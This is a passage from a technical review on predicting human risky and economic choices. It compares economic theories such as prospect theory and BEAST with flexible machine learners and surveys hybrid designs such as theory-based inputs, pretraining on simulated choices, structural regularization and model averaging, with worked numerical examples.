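Andrews and colleagues applied these measures to certainty equivalents for two-outcome lotteries. Their data covered 44 subject pools from 14 papers, with 72 to 8,906 responses per pool. Thirty of the pools came from l'Haridon and Vieider's study of risk preferences in 30 countries.

They compared expected utility and several versions of prospect theory with a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts from the responses to similar lotteries. In cross-validation within each pool, both flexible learners beat expected utility and prospect theory in 38 of the 44 pools. Prospect theory's error was on average only 1.06 times the random forest's.

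The models ranked differently when trained on one pool and tested on another. The table's ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the 1,892 ordered pairs of pools, so they are the 86% forecast intervals. Errors are root-mean-square, in dollars.

| Method | Error within a pool, relative to random forest | Transfer error | Normalised transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
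| Expected utility | 1.21 | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory, γ only | 1.12 | 2.50 to 15.83 | 1.03 to 2.54 | 1.00 to 1.47 |
| Prospect theory, four parameters | 1.06 | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Kernel regression | about 1 | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |
| Random forest | 1 | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |

(The fourth parameter of prospect theory is a separate utility exponent for losses, which some of the lotteries involved.)

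The lower ends of the normalised intervals are almost identical, so every method transfers well between some pairs of pools, but the upper ends differ. The random forest predicted better than four-parameter prospect theory in about 35% of pairs, but rarely by much, and in the worst pair its error was almost 33 times as large. An analyst who chooses prospect theory gives up a little accuracy in many cases to avoid occasional very large errors.

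Expected utility predicted worst within pools but had the lowest upper limit for normalised transfer error. Liang, who worked on the study, argues that a model that predicts imperfectly in many domains can be more valuable than one that predicts very accurately in only one, because people can then use data from one setting to guide decisions in another.

Prospect theory's advantage does not depend entirely on exchangeability. Wu reports that if the target pool may come from a different distribution, the worst-case upper limit for prospect theory is no higher than the random forest's. This holds for all three measures, every Γ and every percentile from the median up. A stricter comparison gives both methods the same target distribution and requires prospect theory to have the lower limit whatever that distribution is. For normalised error, prospect theory meets this requirement only from about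 the 87th percentile up, so the evidence is strongest for large errors.

### Extrapolation or flexibility

One explanation for these results is that flexible learners pick up quirks of the people in the training pool. For example, if people in one pool liked prizes containing the digit 8, a random forest could learn this preference and wrongly apply it to a pool where nobody cares about digits, whereas prospect theory could not learn it. The other explanation is that flexible learners have no good way to extrapolate from the lotteries they have seen to different ones.

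The 30-country study can separate the two because participants in every country priced almost exactly the same lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues used only these pools, the intervals for transfer error were indistinguishable across the methods. If the random forest's main problem were learning local quirks, it should have done worse here too.

Wu then reversed the test, keeping the people the same and changing the lottery. This version pooled people from all 30 countries and treated each of the 24 lotteries they had in common as a separate domain. The economic models transferred much better than the flexible learners, and the gap was even wider than in the original comparison. Training on a single lottery is an extreme test, because a random forest can then only predict the same number for every lottery. But the economic models also did better than the flexible learners after training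 on three or five lotteries.

A third piece of evidence comes from predicting when the random forest will do badly. Andrews and colleagues tried to predict the ratio of its transfer error to prospect theory's from the prizes and probabilities in the training and test lotteries, without using anyone's responses. Together, these features explained about 70% of the variation in the ratio. Features of the training lotteries alone explained 62%, and features of the test lotteries alone explained almost nothing, so the variety of the training lotteries matters most.

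The clearest case is three pools in which every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities differed. A random forest trained on such a pool cannot learn that bigger prizes are worth more, because the prizes never vary. In the 7% of pairs where one of these pools supplied the training data, the random forest's error averaged 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times in all other pairs. That 7% may account for much of the random forest's long upper tail. But 46% of the pairs involve two pools from the 30-country study, where the methods perform about equally. The overall figures therefore combine some very hard tests of extrapolation with many that require almost no extrapolation.

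Flexibility alone is also a poor explanation because prospect theory is itself very flexible for two-outcome lotteries, as its low restrictiveness showed. Its advantage is that its formula specifies how a lottery's value changes with the prizes, and this part of the formula seems roughly right for most people.

More varied training data should therefore help the flexible learners, and it did. Training each method on three pools instead of one shrank the random forest's interval considerably and narrowed the gap, although the economic models still transferred better.

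The result also depends on how the researchers set up the learners. Kernel regression weights each training lottery by exp(−d²/3), where d is its distance from the new lottery. If the prizes enter in dollars without rescaling and the new lottery's prize is 5 dollars higher than any in the training data, each training lottery gets a weight of at most about 0.0002, and the predicted value is implausibly close to zero. The researchers used default settings because tuning the learners within the training pool made transfer worse, but an analyst could choose better variables, such as the certainty equivalent as a share of the prize. The study is good evidence against applying an off-the-shelf learner to new lotteries, but weaker evidence against flexible learners designed for the purpose.

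### Laboratory and online choices

Theory gives much less protection when people respond differently to the same kind of problem. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found this in choices13k, a large online dataset used to compare theories of risky choice. They trained models on either choices13k or the laboratory data from the 2015 competition, and tested them on both. The 2015 data cover only 150 problems, so the network trained on them first learned to reproduce the predictions of BEAST, a psychological model that had done well in the competitions.

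The table gives mean squared errors, multiplied by 100, on held-out problems from each source. The 2018 competition was another laboratory study.

| Training data | Model | Laboratory, 2015 | Laboratory, 2018 | choices13k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 2015 | BEAST | 0.98 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
| Laboratory, 2015 | Network pretrained on BEAST | 0.53 | 0.64 | 2.77 |
| Laboratory, 2015 | Same network with added noise | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.53 |
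| choices13k | Random forest | 1.44 | 1.70 | 1.03 |
| choices13k | Network pretrained on BEAST | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| choices13k | Network without pretraining | 1.94 | 2.38 | 1.30 |

Every model except the version with added noise predicted best on the kind of data it was fitted to. The network trained on laboratory data had about five times as much error on the online data as on the 2015 test problems. BEAST did almost as badly on the online data, so its psychological theory hardly helped.

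The laboratory network learned from few human choices and then had to predict choices on thousands of unfamiliar problems, so poor extrapolation could explain part of its failure. Poor extrapolation is a much less plausible reason why networks trained on choices13k failed to predict the laboratory choices. The choices13k problems came from the same general space as the 2015 problems and covered it far more densely. If people had behaved the same way in both datasets, these networks should have predicted the laboratory choices well, but they did worse than BEAST.

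Few problems appear in both datasets, so Thomas and colleagues compared the predictions of a laboratory-trained network and an online-trained network for the same problems. In a linear regression, the basic description of the gambles explained only 12% of the variance in the networks' disagreement. Adding simple comparisons, such as the difference in expected value, raised this to 49%, and adding features from psychology raised it to 58%. The networks disagreed most when one gamble was clearly better. In these cases, the online-trained network predicted a more even split between the gambles.

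The choices show the same pattern. One gamble stochastically dominates another if its chance of paying at least a given amount is never lower, and is higher for some amounts. In 95% of laboratory problems with a dominant gamble, people chose that gamble between 84% and 100% of the time. The corresponding range in choices13k was 62% to 97%.

Thomas and colleagues suspected that people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, chose more noisily. They tested this by adding two parameters to the laboratory network. A share g of people guess, and the others follow the network's prediction p with its log-odds multiplied by a factor f:

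P = g/2 + (1 − g) · 1 / ( 1 + exp( −f · log( p/(1 − p) ) ) )

The estimates for choices13k were g = 0.276 and f = 0.624. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose a gamble, the scaling reduces this to 86%, and guessing reduces it to 76%. A prediction of 60% falls only to 55%. In a logit model, multiplying the log-odds by 0.624 is the same as multiplying the noise scale by 1.6.

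These two parameters reduced the laboratory network's error on held-out choices13k problems from 2.77 to 1.53, closing 70% of the gap to the best network trained on choices13k. The same adjustment made its predictions of laboratory choices much worse, as one would expect if the extra noise is specific to the online data.

The model is still rough. With 27.6% of people guessing, it cannot predict that more than 86% will choose the same gamble, but larger majorities occur in choices13k. Some of these are due to chance, since only about 19 people answered each problem, but people may also guess less when the better gamble is obvious. We cannot tell from average choice shares whether a quarter of people guess every time or everyone guesses a quarter of the time.

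The finding means that theories that fit choices13k well, whether networks or formulas, describe online participants' inattention as well as their preferences. In Seror's Random Rule Model, for example, two rules that represent inattention received more than half of the weight. A model fitted to choices13k will therefore probably understate how often people pick the better option when they pay close attention.

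Thomas and colleagues' adjustment could also be used to move a model to a new population with little data. The analyst would keep some parameters from the old domain and re-estimate the others in the new one, which Andrews and colleagues call partial transfer. With a few hundred choices from the new population, an analyst could not retrain a large network but could probably estimate a noise scale and a guessing rate. Testing the adjusted model on other people from that population would then show whether a difference in noise is enough to explain the poor transfer. If large errors remain, the analyst should look for differences in preferences or in how people understood the task.

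## Combining theory and flexible learning in one model

A hybrid model combines theoretical assumptions with a component learned flexibly from data. For example, the laboratory network that Thomas and colleagues adjusted for online participants was trained to reproduce BEAST's predictions before it was trained on human choices. Theory can also enter through the learner's inputs, its formula, a penalty during training, or an average taken after training. Where theory enters affects how much data the model needs and whether its parameters are still interpretable.

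### A theory's predictions as inputs

The simplest hybrid uses a theory to create extra inputs for a learner. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* recommends three steps:

1. Start with a quantitative theory that already predicts behaviour fairly well.
2. Break the theory into its component ideas, and express each one as a number for every choice problem.
3. Give a learner these numbers, the theory's own prediction and the raw description of the problem.

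In the earlier choice between 3 dollars for sure and an 80% chance of 4 dollars, the raw inputs are the prizes and probabilities. The components might include the differences between the sure option and the gamble in expected value (−0.2) and in worst outcome (3). The simplified BEAST adds its prediction that 79% of people will take the sure amount. If only 65% of people in the training data take the sure option in problems like this one, a decision tree can learn to predict 65% for such problems and keep BEAST's predictions for other problems.

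The theory's prediction might not have helped, since a learner could in principle combine the components itself. The paper cites a study by Einhorn in which pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease. A statistical formula that combined the features they noted predicted survival far better than their overall judgments did, and adding those judgments to the formula did not always improve its predictions.

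The organisers of the 2018 competition tested this by removing inputs from two hybrids, the winning boosted-tree model and their own random-forest baseline. Both did worse on the test problems without BEAST's prediction, and also when they had the prediction but not its components. The learners had only 210 training problems, probably too few to learn to combine the components as well as BEAST does. The comparison slightly favours the full models, because the organisers did not retune the learners' settings after removing inputs.

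They also tried other theories as inputs. The next table gives the equivalent number of observations (ENO) for each theory alone and for a random forest that received the theory's prediction and 12 numbers describing the problem. It covers the 48 test problems with known probabilities and no feedback. The forest did not receive any of the theories' components.

| Theory | ENO alone | ENO as an input | Reduction in squared error |
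|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.24 | 16.75 | 8% |
| Prospect theory with random choice | 7.24 | 7.57 | 4% |
| Prospect theory without random choice | 0.97 | 6.13 | 83% |
| Decision by sampling | 3.20 | 4.51 | 28% |
| Priority heuristic | 0.57 | 3.72 | 84% |

(Decision by sampling assumes that people judge an amount by comparing it with others they remember.)

Every theory predicted better as an input to the forest than alone. Trees use only the order of a theory's predictions, so a forest can correct a theory that ranks problems well but gives the wrong probabilities. Prospect theory without random choice, for example, predicts that everyone will choose the same option, and the forest turned these all-or-nothing predictions into more realistic shares. But the forest could not make up for a poor theory, and with prospect theory as an input it still predicted far worse than BEAST did alone.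 The comparison lacks a forest with no theory, so we can't tell how much of the priority heuristic's improvement came from the description of the problem.

The approach also worked on two datasets of games in which players take turns. On both, the hybrid predicted better than the theory alone and than versions with only one kind of theoretical input.

The competition winner is now called BEAST-GB, after gradient boosting, the algorithm that builds its trees. In a revised version of the paper, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report that it predicted choices in two large datasets more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also generalised well to unseen experimental contexts.

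Such a model is harder to interpret. The organisers note that the winner's predictions correlate at 0.963 with BEAST's, and suggest explaining the winner's predictions by BEAST's main mechanisms, expected value and the probability of regret. This is reasonable for a typical prediction, but it does not explain the cases where the two models disagree, which are the reason for using the hybrid.

### When theoretical inputs do not help

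Theoretical inputs do not guarantee a good hybrid. *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (2016) describes an entry to the 2015 competition that combined behavioural features with machine learning. The entry reproduced all 14 choice anomalies that the organisers required and beat every learning-based entry that did not use behavioural theory, but it came 14th, behind 13 variants of BEAST.

The choice of learner also matters. Bourgin and colleagues report that, on the 2015 data, adding BEAST's components reduced a neural network's squared error from 0.0739 to 0.0181 and a support vector machine's from 0.0552 to 0.0101. BEAST alone had an error of 0.0099, and of the individual learners given its components, only the random forest did better.

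A more basic problem arises when the theory's inputs are missing. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, studied 1,000 choices between lotteries described only in words. One option might pay 1 for sure, while the other pays 5 with a 23% chance and 2 otherwise. The second option always pays more, but someone told only that the first is consistent and the second suits people who like excitement could reasonably choose the first.

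BEAST needs prizes and probabilities, so Marantz and Plonsky asked a language model to judge from the descriptions which option was better on each of BEAST's components, such as the worst outcome. They then trained a regression model on these judgments. The table compares this regression model with other methods on 100 held-out problems. GPT-4o is a language model that OpenAI released in 2024.

| Method | Squared error |
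|---|---|
| GPT-4o trained on people's choices between described lotteries | 0.0121 |
| The same, also trained on human choices between numerical lotteries | 0.0110 |
| The same, also trained on BEAST's simulated choices instead | 0.0123 |
| Language model prompted to choose as a participant | 0.0170 |
| The same, prompted with personalities based on BEAST | 0.0220 |
| Regression on BEAST's components | 0.0395 |

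Every use of BEAST made predictions worse, though simulated choices did so only slightly. The poor result for the components may partly reflect how Marantz and Plonsky measured them. The language model's output showed only which option was better, so a small advantage and a huge one could look the same.

Theory helped again when the lotteries were numerical. On 104 held-out problems from choices13k, BEAST-GB had an error of 0.0092 or 0.0094 (the paper gives both figures), compared with 0.0104 for GPT-4o trained on the same data. The difference is small for so few test problems, but it suggests that BEAST failed with words more because of how the descriptions were translated than because hybrids are generally weak.

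### Pretraining on simulated choices

A researcher can also use a theory to set a network's starting point. Bourgin and colleagues did this by training networks first on BEAST's predictions and then on human choices. With this method, the researcher doesn't have to break the theory into components, and the trained network takes only the raw description of each problem as input.

The second stage, in which the network learns from people, is called fine-tuning. A simplified example shows how it balances theory and data. Suppose BEAST predicts that 70% of people will choose an option, but only 50% do in the human data. If each pass through the data closes a share s of the remaining gap, the prediction after t passes is

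prediction = 0.50 + (0.70 − 0.50)·(1 − s)^t

With s = 0.1, the prediction is 62% after five passes and 51% after 30. Stopping early keeps the network close to the theory, which is sensible when the human data are few or noisy. In a real network, fine-tuning on one problem also changes predictions for others, so a correction can carry over to problems that no participant faced.

For the 2018 competition, Bourgin and colleagues generated a separate set of about 85,000 artificial problems. During fine-tuning, they cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, to a thousandth of its usual value. The table gives squared errors on the competitions' test problems.

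| Model | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST, in the version for that competition | 0.0099 | 0.0070 |
| Competition winner | 0.0088 | 0.0057 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST, then fine-tuned | 0.0053 | 0.0048 |

The 2018 network's error was 31% lower than BEAST's and 16% lower than the competition winner's. These improvements are weaker evidence than a competition win, because Bourgin and colleagues obtained them after the organisers had published the test data. They also tried about 20,000 combinations of network settings. They warn that researchers can end up tuning models to a public test set, and they collected choices13k partly for this reason.

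On choices13k, a pretrained network fine-tuned on 4% of the human training data, or about 400 problems, had an error of 0.0138, slightly lower than that of a random forest trained on all the data. With the full training set, pretraining sped up training but hardly improved accuracy.

This seems to conflict with the later finding that BEAST-GB beats networks even when data are plentiful. A possible explanation is that fine-tuning can gradually overwrite what a network learned from a theory, whereas a theory supplied as an input remains available throughout training. But BEAST-GB also uses a different kind of learner, so its advantage may not come entirely from the theory.

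### Learning from a Bayesian theory, then from people

*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) extended pretraining to theories of how people learn concepts. In one task, people see a few numbers produced by an unknown computer program and judge which other numbers between 1 and 100 it might produce. A Bayesian theory gives each rule the program might follow a starting probability and updates it as examples arrive.

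Suppose the examples are 8, 80 and 48. Of the numbers up to 100, 12 are multiples of 8 and 50 are even. If the program picks numbers at random from those that fit its rule, it produces these three with probability (1/12)³ under "multiples of 8" and (1/50)³ under "even numbers". If the two rules were equally likely at the start, "multiples of 8" is now about 72 times as likely as "even numbers".

Lake and colleagues created training data by repeatedly drawing a rule from the theory and generating example numbers that fit it. They trained a network to predict from these examples whether another number would also fit the rule. This avoids the difficult calculation of adding up the probabilities of all possible rules for each set of examples. They then fine-tuned the network on human answers. The network had about 30 million parameters, far more than the human data alone could support.

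They repeated this for three other tasks. In two, people learned logical rules for classifying objects, and in the third they learned instructions in an invented language. The table gives log-likelihoods on held-out human answers, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Task | Bayesian theory | Network trained only on theory | Network trained only on people | Network trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
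| Number rules | −31,333 | −31,436 | −31,465 | −28,158 |
| Complex logical rules | −79,023 | −77,250 | −106,926 | −69,424 |
| Simple categories | −5,554 | −5,601 | −5,925 | −5,261 |
| Invented language | not calculated | −466 | −1,654 | −344 |

Training with both stages worked best in every task. Skipping the theory stage hurt performance especially on complex rules and the invented language.

Some of what the network learned also carried over to new people. For the simple categories, Lake and colleagues fine-tuned it on one laboratory's data and tested it on data that another laboratory collected six years later with different instructions and a different format. This achieved 88% of the improvement from fine-tuning on the second laboratory's own data.

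Fine-tuned networks are hard to interpret because they have no parameter for the probability of each rule. Lake and colleagues approximated the network's predictions with a weighted mixture of rules from the original theory. For the examples 8, 80 and 48, the theory gives "multiples of 8" a probability of 0.89. The mixture gives it a weight of 0.26, with 0.24 on "numbers ending in 8" and 0.17 on "even numbers". A strict Bayesian would rule out "numbers ending in 8" because 80 doesn't end in 8, but people seem to be influenced by it.

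This method can only find rules that were in the theory. People also thought the program was likely to produce other numbers in the 80s, which the network did not predict.

The theory that fits best by itself may not be the best one for pretraining a network. The original theory of complex logical rules treated about half of the answers as random noise. Lake and colleagues removed this noise before pretraining so the network could learn the logic first and people's departures from it later. In their informal tests, theories with less noise and a wider range of rules tended to work better. Researchers could check this more carefully by pretraining identical networks on competing theories and fine-tuning them all on the same people's answers.

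### Keeping the formula and learning its parts

Pretraining and theoretical inputs can improve predictions, but the final model has no parameter that a planner could interpret, such as the weight on cost. Planners who need such a parameter can keep the theory's formula and let a network learn only some of its parts.

TasteNet, for example, keeps the logit but lets a network choose its weights from a traveller's characteristics z:

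V_i = β_cost(z)·cost_i + β_time(z)·time_i

Suppose the network gives a lawyer a cost weight of −0.2 per dollar and a student one of −0.5, and gives both a time weight of −4 per hour. The value of time is then 20 dollars an hour for the lawyer and 8 for the student. The analyst does not have to specify in advance how income, age and occupation combine to affect tastes.

The learning logit of Sifringer and co-authors keeps ordinary fixed weights and adds a network term r:

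V_i = β_cost·cost_i + β_time·time_i + r_i(q)

Here q contains variables for which the analyst has no good formula, such as the traveller's age or the purpose of the trip. Theory-based residual networks instead blend a complete theory with a complete network:

V_i = (1 − δ)·V_i(theory) + δ·V_i(network)

If the theory puts the train's utility 1 below the car's, the network puts it 0.5 above, and δ = 0.2, the combined difference is −0.7. The combined model then predicts a 33% share for the train, compared with 27% for the theory alone and 62% for the network alone.

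These formulas can create an identification problem, in which different parameter values produce exactly the same predictions. Suppose an analyst uses the learning logit but also includes cost among the network's inputs. If the true effect of cost is −0.3 per dollar, all the models in the next table are equally accurate, each with a time weight of −6 per hour.

| Cost weight in the formula | Effect of cost in the network | Total effect | Value of time from the formula's weights |
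|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 20 dollars per hour |
| −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 60 dollars per hour |
| +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −12 dollars per hour |

No amount of data, including held-out trips, can show which row is correct. Training will produce one of them, perhaps because of the random starting weights. An analyst who reads β_cost as a taste for money could therefore report almost any value of time.

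Sifringer and co-authors avoid this by keeping the two sets of inputs separate, so that cost and time never enter the network. This works only if cost varies among people with the same q. In the earlier example, commuters from the inner suburbs all pay 2 dollars and those from the outer suburbs all pay 6. Where commuters live therefore determines their fare, and the problem returns if the network takes location as an input. Separating the inputs also prevents the model from capturing that cost matters less to richer travellers, unless the analyst adds this to the formula.

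Another option is to fit the theory first, fix its weights and then train the network on what the theory leaves unexplained. This gives a unique answer, but the weights are the pseudo-true values of the theory alone, with all the problems of misspecification. If the analyst only needs the value of time, calculating it from the total slopes of the combined model is safer. The total effect of cost is −0.3 in every row of the table, so the total slopes always give 20 dollars an hour. The same applies to residual networks. A small δ does not by itself limit the network's influence, because the network can compensate with larger outputs. If δ = 0.2 and the theory's utility difference is −1, a network output of 9 still moves the combined difference to +1.

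Lake and colleagues' number task shows how much accuracy a theory can gain while keeping its formula. They first fitted the starting probability of each of 5,084 rules to the data, and the log-likelihood on new sets of numbers was −31,419, slightly worse than the original theory's −31,333. Fitting so many probabilities to only 178 sets of examples probably caused some overfitting. They then also fitted which numbers each rule tends to produce, which required 518,569 parameters. The log-likelihood rose to −28,737, closing 82% of the gap between the original theory and the pretrained network. But little of the theory remains in this version, because a rule labelled "multiples of 8" could now produce any numbers. We can therefore no longer learn much about what people believe from the rule's probability.

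A less drastic approach is to learn only the theory's existing parameters more efficiently. BEAST simulates 4,000 agents with six properties, such as how many outcomes they imagine, and its creators searched a grid of values for the upper limits of these properties. Ten values for each limit would give a million combinations. In *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model*, Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky rewrote BEAST as a differentiable function, so that an algorithm can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error and adjust all the parameters at once. Their version, AS-BEAST, can learn from larger datasets and remains interpretable.

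A model that keeps a theory's formula also keeps any mistakes in it. TasteNet's utility is still linear in cost, so an extra dollar lowers a given traveller's utility by the same amount on a 2-dollar trip as on a 50-dollar one. An analyst could let the cost weight depend on cost, but the model could then produce almost any demand curve, and the formula would no longer restrict it much.

### Shrinking a flexible model towards theory

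Instead of fixing a formula, an analyst can penalise a flexible model for moving away from a theory. Mao and Zheng (2020), in *Structural Regularization*, first fit the theory to the data and use it to simulate new observations. They then fit a flexible model g to the simulations, which gives the parameter values θ_T that the theory implies. Finally, they fit g to the real data by choosing θ to minimise

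Σ_i ( y_i − g(x_i; θ) )² + λ·‖θ − θ_T‖²

With λ = 0, the result is an ordinary flexible model, and as λ grows it approaches the theory. In a linear model whose inputs are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, each estimate is a weighted average:

θ = θ_data/(1 + λ) + λ·θ_T/(1 + λ)

If the data alone give a slope of −5 and the theory implies −2, the estimate is −4 with λ = 0.5 and −3 with λ = 2. A Bayesian with a normal prior centred on the theory's value would get the same answer. Mao and Zheng fit the theory on one half of the data and the flexible model on the other, so that the same random errors do not affect both stages.

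They tested the method on simulated auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The task was to predict the average winning bid from the number of bidders n. The theory assumes that people bid rationally and that the values they place on the item are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It implies an average winning bid of

(n − 1)/(n + 1)

which is 0.67 with five bidders, 0.94 with 30 and 0.96 with 50. In the first simulation the theory was correct. In the second, bidders were still rational, but most placed a low value on the item, so the theory predicted bids that were much too high.

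The models were trained on 100 auctions with 5 to 30 bidders and tested on auctions with up to 50. The table gives mean squared errors. Since bids lie between 0 and 1, the published figures must be on a different scale, so only comparisons between them are meaningful.

| Simulation | Method | 5 to 30 bidders | More than 30 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory correct | Polynomial | 0.0003 | 118.9 |
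| Theory correct | Theory | 0 | 0 |
| Theory correct | Polynomial shrunk towards theory | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Theory wrong | Polynomial | 0.14 | 595.4 |
| Theory wrong | Theory | 98.5 | 160.6 |
| Theory wrong | Polynomial shrunk towards theory | 0.24 | 12.9 |

When the theory was wrong, shrinking towards it made predictions slightly worse in the observed range but much better beyond it. The wrong theory still helped because it correctly predicted that the winning bid rises with the number of bidders and gradually levels off. The penalty did not apply to the polynomial's constant term, so the data could correct the height of the curve while the theory guided its shape.

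These results probably overstate the method's advantage, because polynomials extrapolate poorly. A simple curve that levels off would have been a stronger baseline, even without any economic theory behind it.

The analyst also has to choose λ. Ordinary cross-validation tends to favor a small λ because it tests the model in the observed range, where a flexible model can predict well with little help from theory. Mao and Zheng therefore use validation data that always include the observations closest to the target. To predict auctions with 50 bidders, for example, an analyst might train on those with up to 25 and check the results on those with 26 to 30. This is a better guide to extrapolation, but it cannot reveal a change that begins only above 30 bidders.

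A third simulation raises doubts about the method's reliability. Its bidders departed from the rational strategy, and Mao and Zheng write that their method again predicted much better outside the observed range. But in their table, the method's error there is 818, compared with 98 for the theory and 19 for the polynomial. Either the table contains a mistake or the method sometimes fails badly. Mao and Zheng also acknowledge that the combined model largely loses its structural interpretation and can't be used to calculate welfare.

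Mao and Zheng describe a related method by Fessler and Kasy (2019). It requires a theory that restricts the parameters of a statistical model, for instance by implying that two price effects are equal. The researcher estimates the effects freely, finds the closest values that satisfy the theory, and moves the estimates part of the way towards them. Suppose the free estimates are 1 and 3, so the closest equal values are both 2. If σ² is the sampling variance of each estimate and τ² is the typical squared departure from the theory, the method multiplies each estimate's distance from 2 by τ²/(τ² + σ²). With σ² = τ² = 1, the estimates become 1.5 and 2.5. With ten times as much data, σ² falls to 0.1 and they become 1.09 and 2.91.

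The data also determine τ², so a theory that fits badly has less influence. Fessler and Kasy proved that their estimates have lower expected squared error than the free estimates. Mao and Zheng point out that this is a general property of this type of shrinkage, which can reduce error even when the target has no theoretical basis. The lower error is therefore not evidence for the theory. The benefit also disappears in large samples, whereas Mao and Zheng's method is meant to improve extrapolation at any sample size.

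### Averaging separately fitted models

The easiest hybrid to build leaves both models alone and averages their predictions:

prediction = w·(theory's prediction) + (1 − w)·(learner's prediction)

The best weight depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Let E_T and E_L be the mean squared errors of the theory and the learner on held-out data, and let C be the average product of their errors. The error of the average is lowest when

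w = (E_L − C) / (E_T + E_L − 2C)

Suppose E_T = 0.010, E_L = 0.014 and C = 0.006. The best weight on the theory is then 0.67, and the weighted average has an error of 0.0087, lower than either model's. If C were 0.010, the best weight would be 1 and the learner would add nothing. An analyst can estimate the weight even from noisy choice shares, because independent sampling noise adds the same amount to E_T, E_L and C and so cancels out.

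Bourgin and colleagues report that an ensemble, or combination of several models, had an error of 0.0070 on the 2015 test problems, compared with 0.0087 for the best single learner that used BEAST's components. But one model in the ensemble also had BEAST's prediction as an input, so combining models may not explain all of the improvement. The pretrained network had an even lower error of 0.0053.

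Because the analyst fits the theory separately, its parameters keep whatever meaning they had, and the network cannot absorb their effects. But these parameters describe only the theory's part of the prediction. If the theory predicts that demand falls by 3 percentage points per dollar and the learner predicts that it rises by 2, an equal average predicts a fall of half a point per dollar. The weight can also be wrong in a new setting, because a learner that predicts best in the training domain will get most of the weight even if the theory would transfer much better.

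Mao and Xu (2020) proposed a weighted ensemble and a doubly robust method for combining structural and statistical models, according to Mao and Zheng. A doubly robust estimate converges to the right answer if either of two models is correct. The best-known version combines a model of people's responses with a model of who receives a treatment.

For example, suppose a railway wants to know what share of commuters would take the train if everyone received a discount. It has offered discounts to 80% of 100 inner-suburb commuters and 20% of 100 outer-suburb commuters, chosen at random within each suburb. Let m_i be the theory's prediction for person i with a discount, e_i the probability of being offered one, and T_i = 1 if the person was offered one and 0 otherwise. With y_i = 1 if the person took the train and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

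(1/N) Σ_i [ m_i + (T_i/e_i)·(y_i − m_i) ]

Suppose the theory predicts a share of 60% in both suburbs, but the true shares with a discount are 50% in the inner suburbs and 30% in the outer suburbs, or 40% overall. The correction is on average 80 × (−0.1)/0.8 = −10 commuters for the inner suburbs and 20 × (−0.3)/0.2 = −30 for the outer suburbs. Subtracting 40 from the predicted 120 commuters gives 80 out of 200, or 40%, which is correct even though the theory is wrong. If the theory were right, the errors y_i − m_i would average zero in each suburb, and a mistake about the probabilities would not matter.

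The method loses this protection if both models are wrong. With the wrong theory and an assumed probability of 0.5 for everyone, the estimate would be 46%. Small probabilities also make the estimate unstable, because someone who had a 2% chance of receiving a discount counts as 50 people in the correction.

### Choosing a design

The table lists suggested starting points for different situations. The data sizes are rough guides, because the amount of data needed also depends on how varied the problems are and how noisy the choices are.

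| Data | Trust in the theory | Need for interpretable parameters | Design to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few hundred problems | Predicts well and has clear components | Low | Theory's prediction and components as inputs to a forest or boosted trees |
| A few hundred problems or fewer | Predicts the main patterns and can simulate many choices | Low | Pretraining on simulated choices, then fine-tuning on people |
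| Thousands of choices with independently varying prices | Formula is credible, but tastes or other influences are unknown | High | Keep the formula and learn its parts from separate inputs |
| Enough for a good fit, but not where forecasts are needed | Shape is credible, but exact values are not | Low | Shrink a flexible model towards the theory |
| Enough to hold out data for choosing the weight | Unclear whether the theory or the learner predicts better | Moderate, for the theory's part only | Weighted average of separately fitted models |
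| Known or well-estimated chances of receiving a treatment | Uncertain | Low, if only an average effect matters | Doubly robust combination |
| Many thousands of varied problems from the target population | Low | Low | Flexible learner alone, with a hybrid as a check |

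## Using a flexible learner to find what a simple model misses

A hybrid keeps the flexible learner in the final model. Researchers can also use the learner only as a guide to where the theory fails, repair the theory themselves, and end up with a model that contains no network at all. The repair cycle has four steps:

1. Fit the theory and the learner to the same data, and list the held-out cases where the learner predicts well and the theory doesn't.
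2. Look for something those cases have in common.
3. Add one interpretable term to the theory that expresses it.
4. Test the new theory on fresh data that played no part in the first three steps.

Cases where both models fail are less useful, because there may be no missed pattern to find. In the Horizon Task, for example, the pooled networks of Luo and colleagues were hardly more accurate than the logistic model, so comparing the two gave little indication of what to add to it.

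### One extra parameter for first moves in games

In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, Fudenberg and Liang (2019) applied this cycle to how people play a game the first time they see it. They took 86 games from six earlier papers. Each game had two players with three possible actions each, and the task was to predict which action most people chose. The level-1 model assumes people pick the action with the highest average payoff against an opponent who plays at random. It was right in 62 games, or 72%. An ensemble of decision trees using strategic properties of each action as inputs was right in 77%.

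In 14 games the trees were right and the level-1 model was wrong. In these games, most people chose an action whose average payoff was close to the highest but whose payoffs varied less. Fudenberg and Liang give an example in an earlier version of the paper. One action pays 40, 100 or 0, depending on what the opponent does, and another pays 45, 50 or 21. The averages are 46.7 and 38.7, so the level-1 model predicts the riskier action, but 81% of people chose the safer one.

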